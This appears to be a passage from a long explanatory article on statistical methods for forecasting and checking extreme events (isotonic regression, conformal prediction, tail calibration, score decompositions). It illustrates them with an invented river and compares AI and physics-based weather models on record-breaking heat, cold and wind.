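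The method takes one level at a time. For the flood line, it sorts past days by their prediction and marks each as a flood (1) or not (0). It then finds the probabilities that fit these marks best, in squared error, without ever falling as the prediction rises. If a group of days with higher predictions had fewer floods than the group before it, the method merges the two and averages them:

| Past prediction | Flood? | Estimated chance of a flood |
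|---|---|---|
| 4.2 m | 0 | 0% |
| 4.5 m | 1 | 50% |
| 4.8 m | 0 | 50% |
| 5.1 m | 1 | 100% |
| 5.4 m | 1 | 100% |

Repeating this for every level in the record gives a full distribution for each prediction. With thousands of past days, the estimates are much less crude than these. Walz and colleagues illustrate the method with 5,114 past forecasts of upper-air temperature over Poland. On the past cases, no other set of distributions that satisfies the assumption has a lower CRPS or a lower threshold-weighted CRPS.

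Only the order of the predictions affects the result. The ideal river model, the one that reports 80% of each departure and the stretched one all put the days in the same order, so they give the same probabilities. The method is therefore useful for comparing models that compress by different amounts. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) applies it to the AI weather model Pangu-Weather, and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses it to compare AI models with physics-based ones. The 2026 comparison fits the distributions to the same period on which it scores them, so it shows the best result each model's output allows, which a forecaster could not have achieved in advance.

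The method gives probability only to outcomes that have already happened, so it always puts the chance of breaking the record at zero. A smoothed version spreads some probability around each past outcome, but it doesn't estimate the shape of the tail. The assumption can also fail in the tail when uncertainty varies. Suppose the river model predicts 4.5 m on a stormy day, with a standard deviation of 0.9 m, and 4.8 m on a settled day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The chance of passing 6 m is 4.8% on the stormy day and 0.1% on the settled day, although the settled day has the higher prediction.

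### Correcting an ensemble

Ensemble model output statistics also uses the spread of an ensemble. The forecaster chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal, and fits two simple formulas to past forecasts:

mean = a + b × ensemble average

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

Forecasters usually choose the four numbers that minimise the CRPS, as Wessel and colleagues did for the simple formulas they trained on UK winds.

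Suppose a river ensemble's average shows only 80% of each departure from normal, and its members have too little spread. A fit might give a = −0.75, b = 1.25, c = 0.18 and d = 2. On a day when the members average 4.60 m, the corrected mean is 5.00 m. If the members' standard deviation is 0.3 m, the corrected standard deviation is 0.6 m and the chance of a flood is 29%. If the members' standard deviation is 0.6 m, the corrected value is 0.95 m and the chance is 36%.

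The method fits only four numbers, so it needs far less data than isotonic regression. It can also give a probability to levels higher than any on record, but the accuracy of that probability depends on the chosen family of distributions.

Forecasters can also change how they combine the members into one number. Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, forecast extreme heat with 50 members. They convert each member's temperature to a score s from 0 to 1, its rank in the usual range for that place and season, and combine the scores with a power mean:

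combined score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p grows, it approaches the highest member's score. Suppose all the members of one ensemble score 0.80, while half of another's score 0.60 and half score 0.99. Their ordinary averages are almost equal. With p = 10, the first ensemble still scores 0.80, but the second scores 0.92 because the members that show extreme heat count for more.

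At every threshold, the power mean separated hot days from others better than the ordinary average did, and its advantage grew as the heat got rarer. But Collard and colleagues didn't compare it with counting the members above the threshold, which also separates the two ensembles in the example. They measured only how well the scores ranked the days. The scores aren't probabilities, so a user would still have to calibrate them before applying a cost rule.

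### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or an upper limit with a guaranteed chance of containing the outcome, whatever model made the prediction. For an upper limit on the river, the steps are:

1. Train the model on part of the data and set aside n other cases for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, calculate a score, which is the actual level minus the predicted one.
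3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a limit that should hold 90% of the time, take the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that score to each new prediction.

With 99 calibration days, the method uses the 90th lowest score, which is about 0.77 m for the ideal model. When the model predicts 5.00 m, the limit is about 5.77 m.

The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new day's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is at or below the 90th lowest calibration score at least 90% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, though a poor model produces a looser limit. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps to ranges output by language models.

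The method needs many calibration cases to set limits for extremes. With n cases ranked from lowest to highest score, a 99.9% limit uses the score in position 0.999 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 cases, that is the 999th score, which is the highest. With 998 cases, it is still the 999th, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the limit to infinity, which satisfies the guarantee but is no use to a dam operator.

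Even with 999 cases, the limit depends on one extreme error. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a forecaster might have collected, so the limit from a particular set can be too low. For about one set in seven, the river will pass the limit more than twice as often as the stated 1 day in 1,000.

The guarantee also applies to all days taken together, not to each kind of day. Suppose 1 day in 10 is stormy, and prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 m on stormy days and 0.3 m on settled days. A 99% limit then adds about 1.16 m to every prediction. The river exceeds this limit almost never on settled days but on about 1 stormy day in 10, so the limit is least reliable on the days the town most needs it. No method can guarantee the right coverage for every set of inputs without further assumptions. Developers can reduce the problem by starting from a model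 that predicts a high quantile for each day and measuring the scores from that quantile, so that stormy days start with a higher limit.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke extend the method beyond the calibration data in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025). They fit a generalized Pareto curve to the highest 5% of the scores and use it to estimate the required quantile. This estimate was often too low in small samples, so they use the upper end of its confidence interval instead. For a 99.9% limit, they can take the upper end of a 99.95% interval for the 99.95% quantile, since 0.9995 × 0.9995 is about 0.999.

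In simulations with heavy-tailed data, this method gave finite limits that met their target in nearly every setting, even for 1-in-100,000 events with 1,000 calibration cases. It also worked on average with a deliberately unsuitable starting model, but in that hardest setting, calculating the preferred interval failed in up to 85% of runs. The recommended fallback is a resampling method. The limits were higher than necessary for less extreme levels and for light-tailed data.

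They then forecast the next day's flow of the Aare in Bern, calibrating on 10 years of data and testing on the next 38. Because floods there are seasonal, they gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year. This reduced the effective amount of data, so ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite 99.9% limits even with five years of calibration days. The extended method gave finite limits that met their targets for every starting model, even at 99.99%, where the river should exceed the limit only 1.4 times on average during the test.

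The extension lacks the exact guarantee because its limits are only as accurate as the fitted tail. Both versions also depend on the future resembling the calibration period. Pasche and colleagues ended their test in 1999 because the river's behaviour changed so much afterwards.

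## How can forecasts of rare events be checked?

The usual way to check a forecast is to average its score over all past cases, but errors about extremes barely change that average. Suppose a forecaster gives the true distribution of a river's level every day, except that they move all the probability above the flood line onto the line itself. This forecaster always rules out a flood, yet their average CRPS is only about 0.2% worse than the ideal forecaster's, because on most days a flood is so unlikely that the two forecasts are nearly identical.

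### The forecaster's dilemma

The obvious repair is to score only the days when the river flooded, but that rewards the wrong forecaster. Compare the ideal river model with an alarmist who announces 6 m every morning:

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all days | Average squared error, flood days only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Always 6 m | 10.00 | 0.21 |

A forecaster who predicts a flood every day beats an honest one when only flood days are scored, because the false alarms on the other 9,900 of 10,000 days don't count. *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes how forecasters who know that people will judge them only after disasters have to choose between honest forecasts and good reviews. The paper's examples include the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and Italy's supreme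 court acquitted them in 2015.

The same flaw occurs in everyday reviews. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that checks its demand forecast only when strawberries sell out by midday, so it reviews only days of unusually high demand.

Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor a worse forecaster, even when each forecast is a whole distribution. In a simulation from *Forecaster's Dilemma*, a perfect forecaster knew the predictable part of the outcome, which made up a third of its variance. An "extremist" shifted every perfect forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. This didn't happen when the outcome was highly predictable, because a good forecast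 is then close to the outcome even in extreme cases.

The threshold-weighted CRPS, which also counts quiet days, restored the perfect forecaster to first place, with a score of 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. But a third forecaster, who knew nothing about each case and always forecast the overall distribution, scored 0.019. The weighted score therefore penalized the extremist heavily but gave little credit for knowledge of the tail.

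For single-number forecasts, the threshold-weighted squared error also counts false alarms. Biegert and colleagues point out that it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold, on opposite sides. A town that fears a missed flood more than a false alarm might therefore rank the forecasts differently.

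### Checking the count and the sizes

Scores compare forecasters with one another. Statisticians check whether one forecaster's probabilities can be trusted by testing their calibration, usually with the probability integral transform, or PIT. This is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that happened. If the model predicts a normal distribution with a mean of 5.00 m and a standard deviation of 0.6 m, and the river reaches 5.77 m, the PIT is 0.9. If the forecasts are well calibrated, then over many forecasts about a tenth of the PIT values fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1.

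Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, adapt this check to extremes. The chance of passing a very high level is the chance of passing a lower threshold multiplied by the chance of passing the high level once the threshold is passed. A forecast is tail calibrated if it gets both of these chances right as the threshold rises.

The check on the first part is the occurrence ratio:

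occurrence ratio = number of times the outcome passed the threshold / sum of the forecast chances of passing it

The second part needs only the cases that passed the threshold. For each one, the conditional PIT is the position of the outcome within the part of the forecast above the threshold:

conditional PIT = 1 − (forecast chance of passing the level actually reached) / (forecast chance of passing the threshold)

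These positions should also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wessel and colleagues define tail calibration at a fixed threshold because nobody can observe the limit. Their tail penalty uses the same two quantities.

Suppose a forecaster's daily flood chances over 500 days add up to 5, and the river floods five times. The occurrence ratio is exactly 1. The sizes of the floods look much worse:

| Flood | Forecast chance of a flood that day | Forecast chance of passing the level reached | Conditional PIT |
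|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20% | 2% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.98 |

Four of the five positions are 0.8 or higher. If the forecasts were correct, that would happen less than 1% of the time, so this forecaster probably underestimates the size of floods.

Conversely, if a forecaster halves every probability above the flood line, both chances in the conditional PIT also halve, so the positions don't change, but the occurrence ratio is 2.

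Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster who gets the count right on average but the sizes badly wrong. Each day has its own typical size of outcome, but the forecaster uses the value from an unrelated day. The largest outcomes come on days when the typical size is large, and on those days the forecaster usually expects an ordinary size. As the threshold rises, the positions concentrate at 1.

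### Calibrated overall and wrong in the tail

The earlier river with heavy-tailed surprises shows how a forecast can pass the ordinary check and fail these two. The developer fitted a normal curve to the surprises using the CRPS, which gave a standard deviation of about 0.43 m. Take as the threshold a level 1.2 m above each day's prediction. (Allen and colleagues allow thresholds that change from case to case.)

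| Check | Correct forecast | Fitted normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes in each tenth of the forecast | 10% | 8% to 11% |
| Occurrence ratio, 1.2 m above the prediction | 1 | about 7 |
| Share of conditional PIT values above 0.9 | 10% | about 57% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see little to worry about.

Allen and colleagues found the same thing in real rainfall forecasts. They used 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles. The raw forecasts came from ECMWF's 51-member physics-based ensemble. Two corrected versions applied ensemble model output statistics, the method described earlier. One fitted a logistic distribution, a common choice shaped much like a bell curve, and the other fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, which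 can have a heavier tail.

The raw ensemble was too narrow and too wet overall, and its tail calibration got worse as the threshold rose. The logistic and extreme value corrections were both well calibrated overall. Above the thresholds, the extreme value version looked good on the plots, but the logistic version was badly miscalibrated because its tail was too light. The logistic version still had a better average CRPS by about 1%, so a weather service that chose by average score would have picked the forecast with the wrong tail.

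The extreme value version did less well on formal tests. At 5 and 10 mm, a test of whether the sizes were right gave p-values of 0.00 and 0.01. (A p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the forecasts were correct.) At 15 mm it passed the size test with a p-value of 0.83, but its result on the count test was borderline, at 0.04. The other versions had p-values of practically zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm. All these tests assume that the cases are independent, but rainfall at neighbouring stations is not, so the p-values are probably too small.

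A forecast can pass both checks without being useful. The forecaster who announces the river's overall distribution every morning, with its 1% chance of a flood, passes them. Splitting the days by what the forecaster could have known exposes the problem. On days when the ideal model predicts more than 4 m, this forecaster's occurrence ratio is about 9, and on all other days it is about 0.1. Allen and colleagues recommend this kind of split, and suggest preferring forecasts that stay tail calibrated when the check uses more information.

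### Splitting a score into three parts

An average score mixes up how much a forecast knows with how well its numbers match reality. Statisticians separate the two by recalibrating the forecast, which means replacing each prediction with the average outcome that followed predictions like it, and scoring it again:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall average. Discrimination is the improvement on that by the recalibrated forecast, and miscalibration is how much the original forecast loses by not being recalibrated. For squared error, the parts on the river are:

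| Forecast | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Reports 80% of each departure | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Stretched to the full range | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Always 3 m | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always 6 m | 1.00 | 0 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The first three forecasts contain the same information, and a developer can correct the second and third by multiplying each by a constant. Recalibration would change "always 6 m" to "always 3 m" and cut its average squared error to 1.00, but it can't give either constant forecast any discrimination.

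*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares three models' forecasts of the 1% Value-at-Risk for the main S&P 500 futures contract from 2008 to 2021. This is the one-day return that the contract should fall below on 1 day in 100. HAR uses price movements within each day, GARCH is a standard volatility model, and historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of returns over the past 250 trading days. Lower scores are better, and the uncertainty part of the score is 5.58 for all three models.

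| Forecast | Average score | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.02 | 1.83 | 0.27 | fails |
| GARCH | 4.09 | 1.64 | 0.15 | fails |
| Historical simulation | 5.11 | 0.54 | 0.08 | passes |

The worst forecast is the only one that passes the calibration test. Bank rules under the international Basel framework rely on such tests. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that these rules could reject the most informative forecast and accept one that reacts slowly to a crisis.

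The split depends on the method used to recalibrate the forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke use a straight line, partly because it resists overfitting. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) splits the CRPS with the isotonic method described earlier. The isotonic method is more flexible, but it can fit chance patterns in the test cases and so make the forecast look more miscalibrated than it is.

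Scores that emphasise the tail can also be split into components, as Biegert and colleagues do for AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the split when the score covers only observed extremes, because a forecast would count as calibrated on those cases only if it predicted an extreme every time.

### What no score can measure

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no score can assess certain properties of a tail, including the shape parameter of a heavy tail and the highest possible outcome.

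No score can ensure that reporting the true tail shape always gives the best average. If one did, a report of 0.1 would have a better average score than a report of 0.3 for a distribution with shape 0.1. Mixing in a share λ of a distribution with shape 0.3 gives the mixture shape 0.3, however small λ is, because the heavier tail eventually dominates. The report of 0.3 would then need the better average. But the average score over a mixture is the weighted average of the scores over its parts, so the gap between the two reports changes linearly with λ. Since the report of 0.1 is better by a definite margin when λ is zero, it must still be better when λ is tiny, which is a contradiction.

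Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that once daily rain passes 50 mm, the excess has a tail with shape 0 and scale 10 mm. A forecaster gives this distribution but mixes in one part in 1,000 of a tail with shape 0.3. On such a day the true chance of passing 350 mm is about 1 in 10 trillion, but the forecast chance is about 1 in 2 million. The ideal forecast's average CRPS on these days is 5 mm, and the mixture's is worse by only about 0.0000002 mm. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can score as close to the ideal forecast as the forecaster likes. Allen and colleagues add that using several scores together doesn't help.

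Despite this result, high quantiles have good scores, and so does the average loss beyond a quantile if the forecaster also reports the quantile. As Brehmer and Strokorb say, users mostly want these quantities, and the shape is a tool for extrapolating to them. The proof also assumes that the possible distributions include mixtures. An analyst who assumes that the tail is a generalized Pareto curve can still estimate its shape by maximum likelihood, but has to justify that assumption in some other way.

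The available data also limit what checks for tail calibration can detect. In the rain example, the occurrence ratio at 100 mm is 0.99, and no realistic record would be long enough to distinguish that from 1. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists the Brehmer–Strokorb result among its limitations and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

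### How many cases are enough?

If an event has a 1% chance in each of 1,000 independent cases, a perfect forecaster expects 10 events. At least 95% of the time, between 4 and 17 will occur, so the occurrence ratio (observed events divided by expected events) can range from 0.4 to 1.7 by chance.

| Cases | Expected events | Usual range of events | Usual range of the occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
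| 1,000 | 10 | 4 to 17 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 81 to 120 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | about 940 to 1,060 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

If a forecaster gives an event a 0.5% chance when the true chance is 1%, a standard test at the 5% level with 1,000 cases would detect the error only about 42% of the time. For an event with a 0.1% daily chance, collecting 100 examples at one place would take about 100,000 days, or 274 years.

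*Forecaster's Dilemma* found little sign in its simulations that scores focused on the tail need fewer cases to identify the better forecast. One simulation compared the true distribution, a normal, with a heavier-tailed Student's t, using samples large enough that five outcomes were expected beyond the threshold. For thresholds far out in the tail, a test based on the ordinary likelihood of all the data picked the right forecast much more often than tests based on tail-weighted scores. A theorem explains part of this. When one of two candidate distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all the data, so ignoring the middle discards evidence. In practice neither candidate is exactly true, and a forecast can score better because its middle is accurate even though its tail is wrong, as the logistic rain forecast did.

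Most researchers collect enough rare events by pooling places and dates. A hundred stations over 1,000 days give 100,000 cases and about 1,000 events with a 1% chance of occurring. But if storms arrive unpredictably and each hits 20 stations at once, those 1,000 events come from about 50 storms. The occurrence ratio of a perfect forecaster then ranges from roughly 0.7 to 1.3, instead of the 0.94 to 1.06 expected if the events were independent.

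A good forecast usually predicts part of a storm, and only the part it misses produces errors shared across places and times. Forecast scores are therefore usually less dependent on one another than the weather itself is. Biegert and colleagues make this point about their own confidence intervals, which treat scores as independent over space and time, but they still expect that allowing for the dependence would widen the intervals.

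Forecast errors on neighbouring days are also correlated. For example, five-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share four days of unpredictable weather. The usual test for comparing two forecasts can allow for this by including the correlation between nearby days in its noise estimate. For correlation between stations, a simple remedy is to resample whole days, keeping all the stations together, and see how much the result varies.

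Pooling stations can also hide errors that cancel. If the forecast probabilities are half the correct value at some stations and 1.5 times the correct value at an equal number of others, the pooled ratio is 1. If all stations share one threshold, the wettest stations also supply most of the events. Allen and colleagues repeated their rainfall analysis with a separate threshold for each station and reached similar conclusions.

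### Extremes in several variables

Some disasters depend on several quantities at once, such as electricity demand in many districts during the same hour. Averaging the CRPS over the districts can't detect the error in a forecast that gets each district right but wrongly treats them as independent.

*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a way to score forecasts of rare events by censoring. The user defines a region of joint outcomes that matter, such as those in which total demand exceeds capacity. The method replaces every simulated path outside that region with one fixed average path. It then measures how similar the forecast paths are to the real ones, taking account of timing and of how the variables move together. Forecasts that differ only in outcomes outside the region therefore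 get the same score, while a forecast that puts too little probability in the region, or the wrong pattern, gets a worse one.

The researchers tested this on electricity use during extreme weather by checking whether each score ranked forecasting models in the same order as their skill at predicting the events. For tropical storms, the rank correlation was 0.86 for one censored score and 0.23 for the CRPS. For ordinary thunderstorms, a plain quantile loss did better than the censored score (0.62 against 0.52). Redhead and colleagues advise using a censored score together with an uncensored one, because a censored score can't distinguish between two models that perform equally well in a storm but very differently the rest of the year.

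## Do AI weather models understate record-breaking weather?

AI weather models that give a single forecast understate record heat, cold and wind. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think that these models can't forecast weather beyond the range of their training data. Others think that most of the shortfall arises because a single forecast predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which necessarily varies less than the outcomes themselves, and that a model can avoid this by producing an ensemble of forecasts. For heat, the evidence so far favours the second view. But AI ensembles still forecast tropical cyclone winds that are too weak.

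### The evidence against AI models

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. All four give one forecast for each place and time. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, and *Science Advances* published the final version in April 2026.

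To find records, Zhang and colleagues used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which is also the main training data for the AI models. ERA5 divides the globe into cells about 28 km wide at the equator. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They counted any value in 2020 beyond these limits as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so these records are not separate events.

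Over all the weather of 2020, all three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all except Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors at almost all lead times. The gap was widest in the first few days and narrowed after day five. The pattern was the same in 2018, in different seasons and across climate zones.

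The AI models also forecast too few records. They were generally too cool on record hot days and too warm on record cold days, and in two-day forecasts their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES's errors on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it only mildly understated large heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, a limit that physical equations don't impose.

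Errors that grow with the size of the extreme don't prove that there is a cap. These comparisons select days by what happened, and even an ideal conditional mean falls further short on larger extremes. It is harder to explain in this way why Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap at short range. Suppose the invented river reaches 6 m, and one forecast keeps the river's full range while another is the ideal, narrower version of the same forecast. If the full-range forecast has a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, its typical error is 0.35 m, and the narrower version's is 0.42 m. At a correlation of 0.8, the errors are 0.85 m and 1.18 m. Compression alone would therefore make the gap small at first and wider as the forecasts lose skill.

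One possible reason is that the AI models compress their short-range forecasts more than necessary, which training over several forecast steps can cause. Another possible reason is that the main comparison scores the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and scored every model against the operational analysis. HRES still performed best, even though the operational GraphCast was trained on data from 2016 to 2021, including the test year. But this comparison also has a problem, because the record limits still came from ERA5, while the operational analysis has a finer grid and probably shows stronger local winds. That analysis contains 338,235 wind records, more than six times as many as ERA5,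 so many of them may reflect differences between the two datasets.

### Two checks that count false alarms

Scoring only observed records rewards models that exaggerate, so Zhang and colleagues added two checks. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of the forecasts' usual spread. At each shift they calculated precision, the share of forecast records that happened, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall, for all three kinds of record and at all lead times.

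This is the paper's strongest evidence. The shift lets a model whose forecasts run low catch as many records as HRES, and each false alarm lowers its precision. However, the main version again used separate reference data for each model.

The other check selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record. HRES again had smaller errors. This check doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts, because a forecast record that doesn't happen counts as an error. But it leaves out every record that only one of the models forecast, and HRES forecasts records far more often than GraphCast.

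### Changing the score changes the ranking

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, tested how much the result depends on the score. They compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora on record heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. They started all four models from the same analysis and scored them against it at lead times from one to ten days.

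| Score | Ranking on records |
|---|---|
| Squared error, only when a record happened | HRES generally best at all lead times, Pangu-Weather generally worst |
| Threshold-weighted squared error, all cases | HRES worst at longer lead times, Aurora generally best |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration, all cases | HRES best at short lead times, Aurora and GraphCast often better later |

The table shows the results for heat. The top row reproduces the main finding of Zhang and colleagues. The second row uses the same models and data but ranks the models in the opposite order. The forecast counts show why. The last two columns are scaled to 1,000 observed records. Frequency bias is the number of records a model forecast divided by the number observed.

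| Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Records caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 531 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 301 | 298 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 268 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 184 | 182 |

HRES catches about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raises almost nine times as many false alarms. Which is better depends on how much protection costs relative to the harm it prevents. Suppose a city opens cooling centres whenever the forecast shows a record, and that doing so costs a tenth as much as the harm it prevents. Over 1,000 records, the combined cost of opening the centres and of the harm not prevented equals the harm from 621 unprotected records with HRES and 770 with Aurora. If opening the centres costs half as much as the harm, the totals are 1,229 for HRES and 922 for Aurora, so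 following HRES would be worse than never opening them. The two models' totals are equal when opening the centres costs about 23% of the harm.

By these counts, GraphCast forecast 0.60 heat records for each one observed and HRES forecast 1.52, so at most 39% of HRES's forecast records could coincide with one from GraphCast. If 2020 was similar, the forecast-based check left out at least 61% of HRES's forecast heat records, probably including many of its false alarms.

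Biegert and colleagues then split the threshold-weighted squared error into discrimination and miscalibration. Discrimination was similar for all four models, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, so their forecasts contain roughly the same information about records. Miscalibration differed much more, and HRES's grew sharply with lead time. But a forecast is calibrated in this sense when it equals the average outcome, and HRES simulates one possible outcome instead.

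The results for HRES also depend on the region. When Biegert and colleagues included the oceans and Antarctica, HRES's frequency bias for heat fell from 1.52 to 0.36, and its miss rate rose from 47% to 84%. With these regions included, Aurora had smaller errors than HRES on observed heat records at every lead time, even under the score that favours HRES. HRES kept its advantage for cold and wind under that score.

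An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), found the AI models' forecasts more informative than the physics-based ones. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rain in 2020 at every lead time tested. The comparison uses a coarse grid of 1.5 degrees, about 165 km at the equator, which averages out many local extremes.

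Those scores come from probability distributions fitted to the same year being scored. The researchers tested whether this matters, for Pangu-Weather and HRES only, by fitting the distributions to 2018 and 2019 and scoring 2020. The ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The gap between the new scores and the original ones generally widened for rarer events, so the original scores overstate skill more for records than for moderate extremes.

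### AI ensembles on record heat

Using ensembles avoids comparing a conditional mean with a single simulated future, which is a different kind of forecast. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 (the operational form of FGN) and WeatherGen (the operational form of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used land temperatures in 2022, forecast from 12 hours to five days ahead. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble that they had corrected with ensemble model output statistics, because weather services usually correct their ensembles before issuing forecasts.

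| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Occurrence ratio for records, 3 days ahead | Records above every ensemble member, all lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Corrected physics-based ensemble | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The Brier score counts every case, whether or not a record happened, so exaggeration can't explain the AI models' lead. The occurrence ratios show that records were 48% more common than the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were almost exactly right on average. The correction gave records too much probability.

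The last column is weaker evidence because it covers only records that happened, and even a perfect ensemble does badly on this measure. On the invented river, every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble would be below the actual level on about 2% of all days, but on about a quarter of flood days. A forecaster can also lower this share by forecasting too many extremes. The corrected ensemble does well on this measure even though its occurrence ratio is 0.72.

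Wessel and colleagues also checked the sizes of the records. If a cap held the AI forecasts down, the actual temperatures would cluster near the top of the part of the forecast distribution above the old record. For both AI ensembles, they were spread almost evenly through that part. This is evidence against a cap for typical records. It is weaker evidence about the few that break the old record by a wide margin, because small margins are much more common and dominate the result.

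The study also explains why HRES did well in the earlier comparison. On days with record heat, HRES was warmer than the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases and had much smaller errors, although both use the same physics. Averaging narrows the range of physics-based forecasts too, so a large part of HRES's advantage over the AI models comes from comparing a single simulation with an average.

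The physics-based ensemble may also have improved since then. Its grid spacing was about 18 km in 2022, and ECMWF halved it in June 2023.

### Which records count depends on the reference data

Wessel and colleagues scored the models against ECMWF's operational analysis, and the models' ranking partly depends on that choice. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but 317,268 cases appear in both. The two datasets differ most over mountains and coasts, where the finer grid of the operational analysis captures local detail.

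When the researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead. For records, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score than both AI ensembles three days ahead, when the forecasts were for midnight GMT. The AI ensembles were ahead at three and a half days, when the forecasts were for noon GMT and it was daytime over most of the land. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against the operational analysis. An AI model learns the quirks of its training data, and this improves its score when the same dataset is used to define records.

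For a more independent test, the researchers used readings from 5,778 weather stations. Neither AI model had trained directly on these, although both ERA5 and the operational analysis use station data. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. At three days, WeatherNext 2's gain was less than half of the 24% measured against the operational analysis. Part of the drop could come from local effects that no model's grid can represent, which add error to every forecast. The AI ensembles still scored better, so their lead on record heat in 2022 doesn't depend only on the choice of dataset.

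### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Records in a single grid cell don't fully test extrapolation, because a temperature that is new for one place may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by changing the model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

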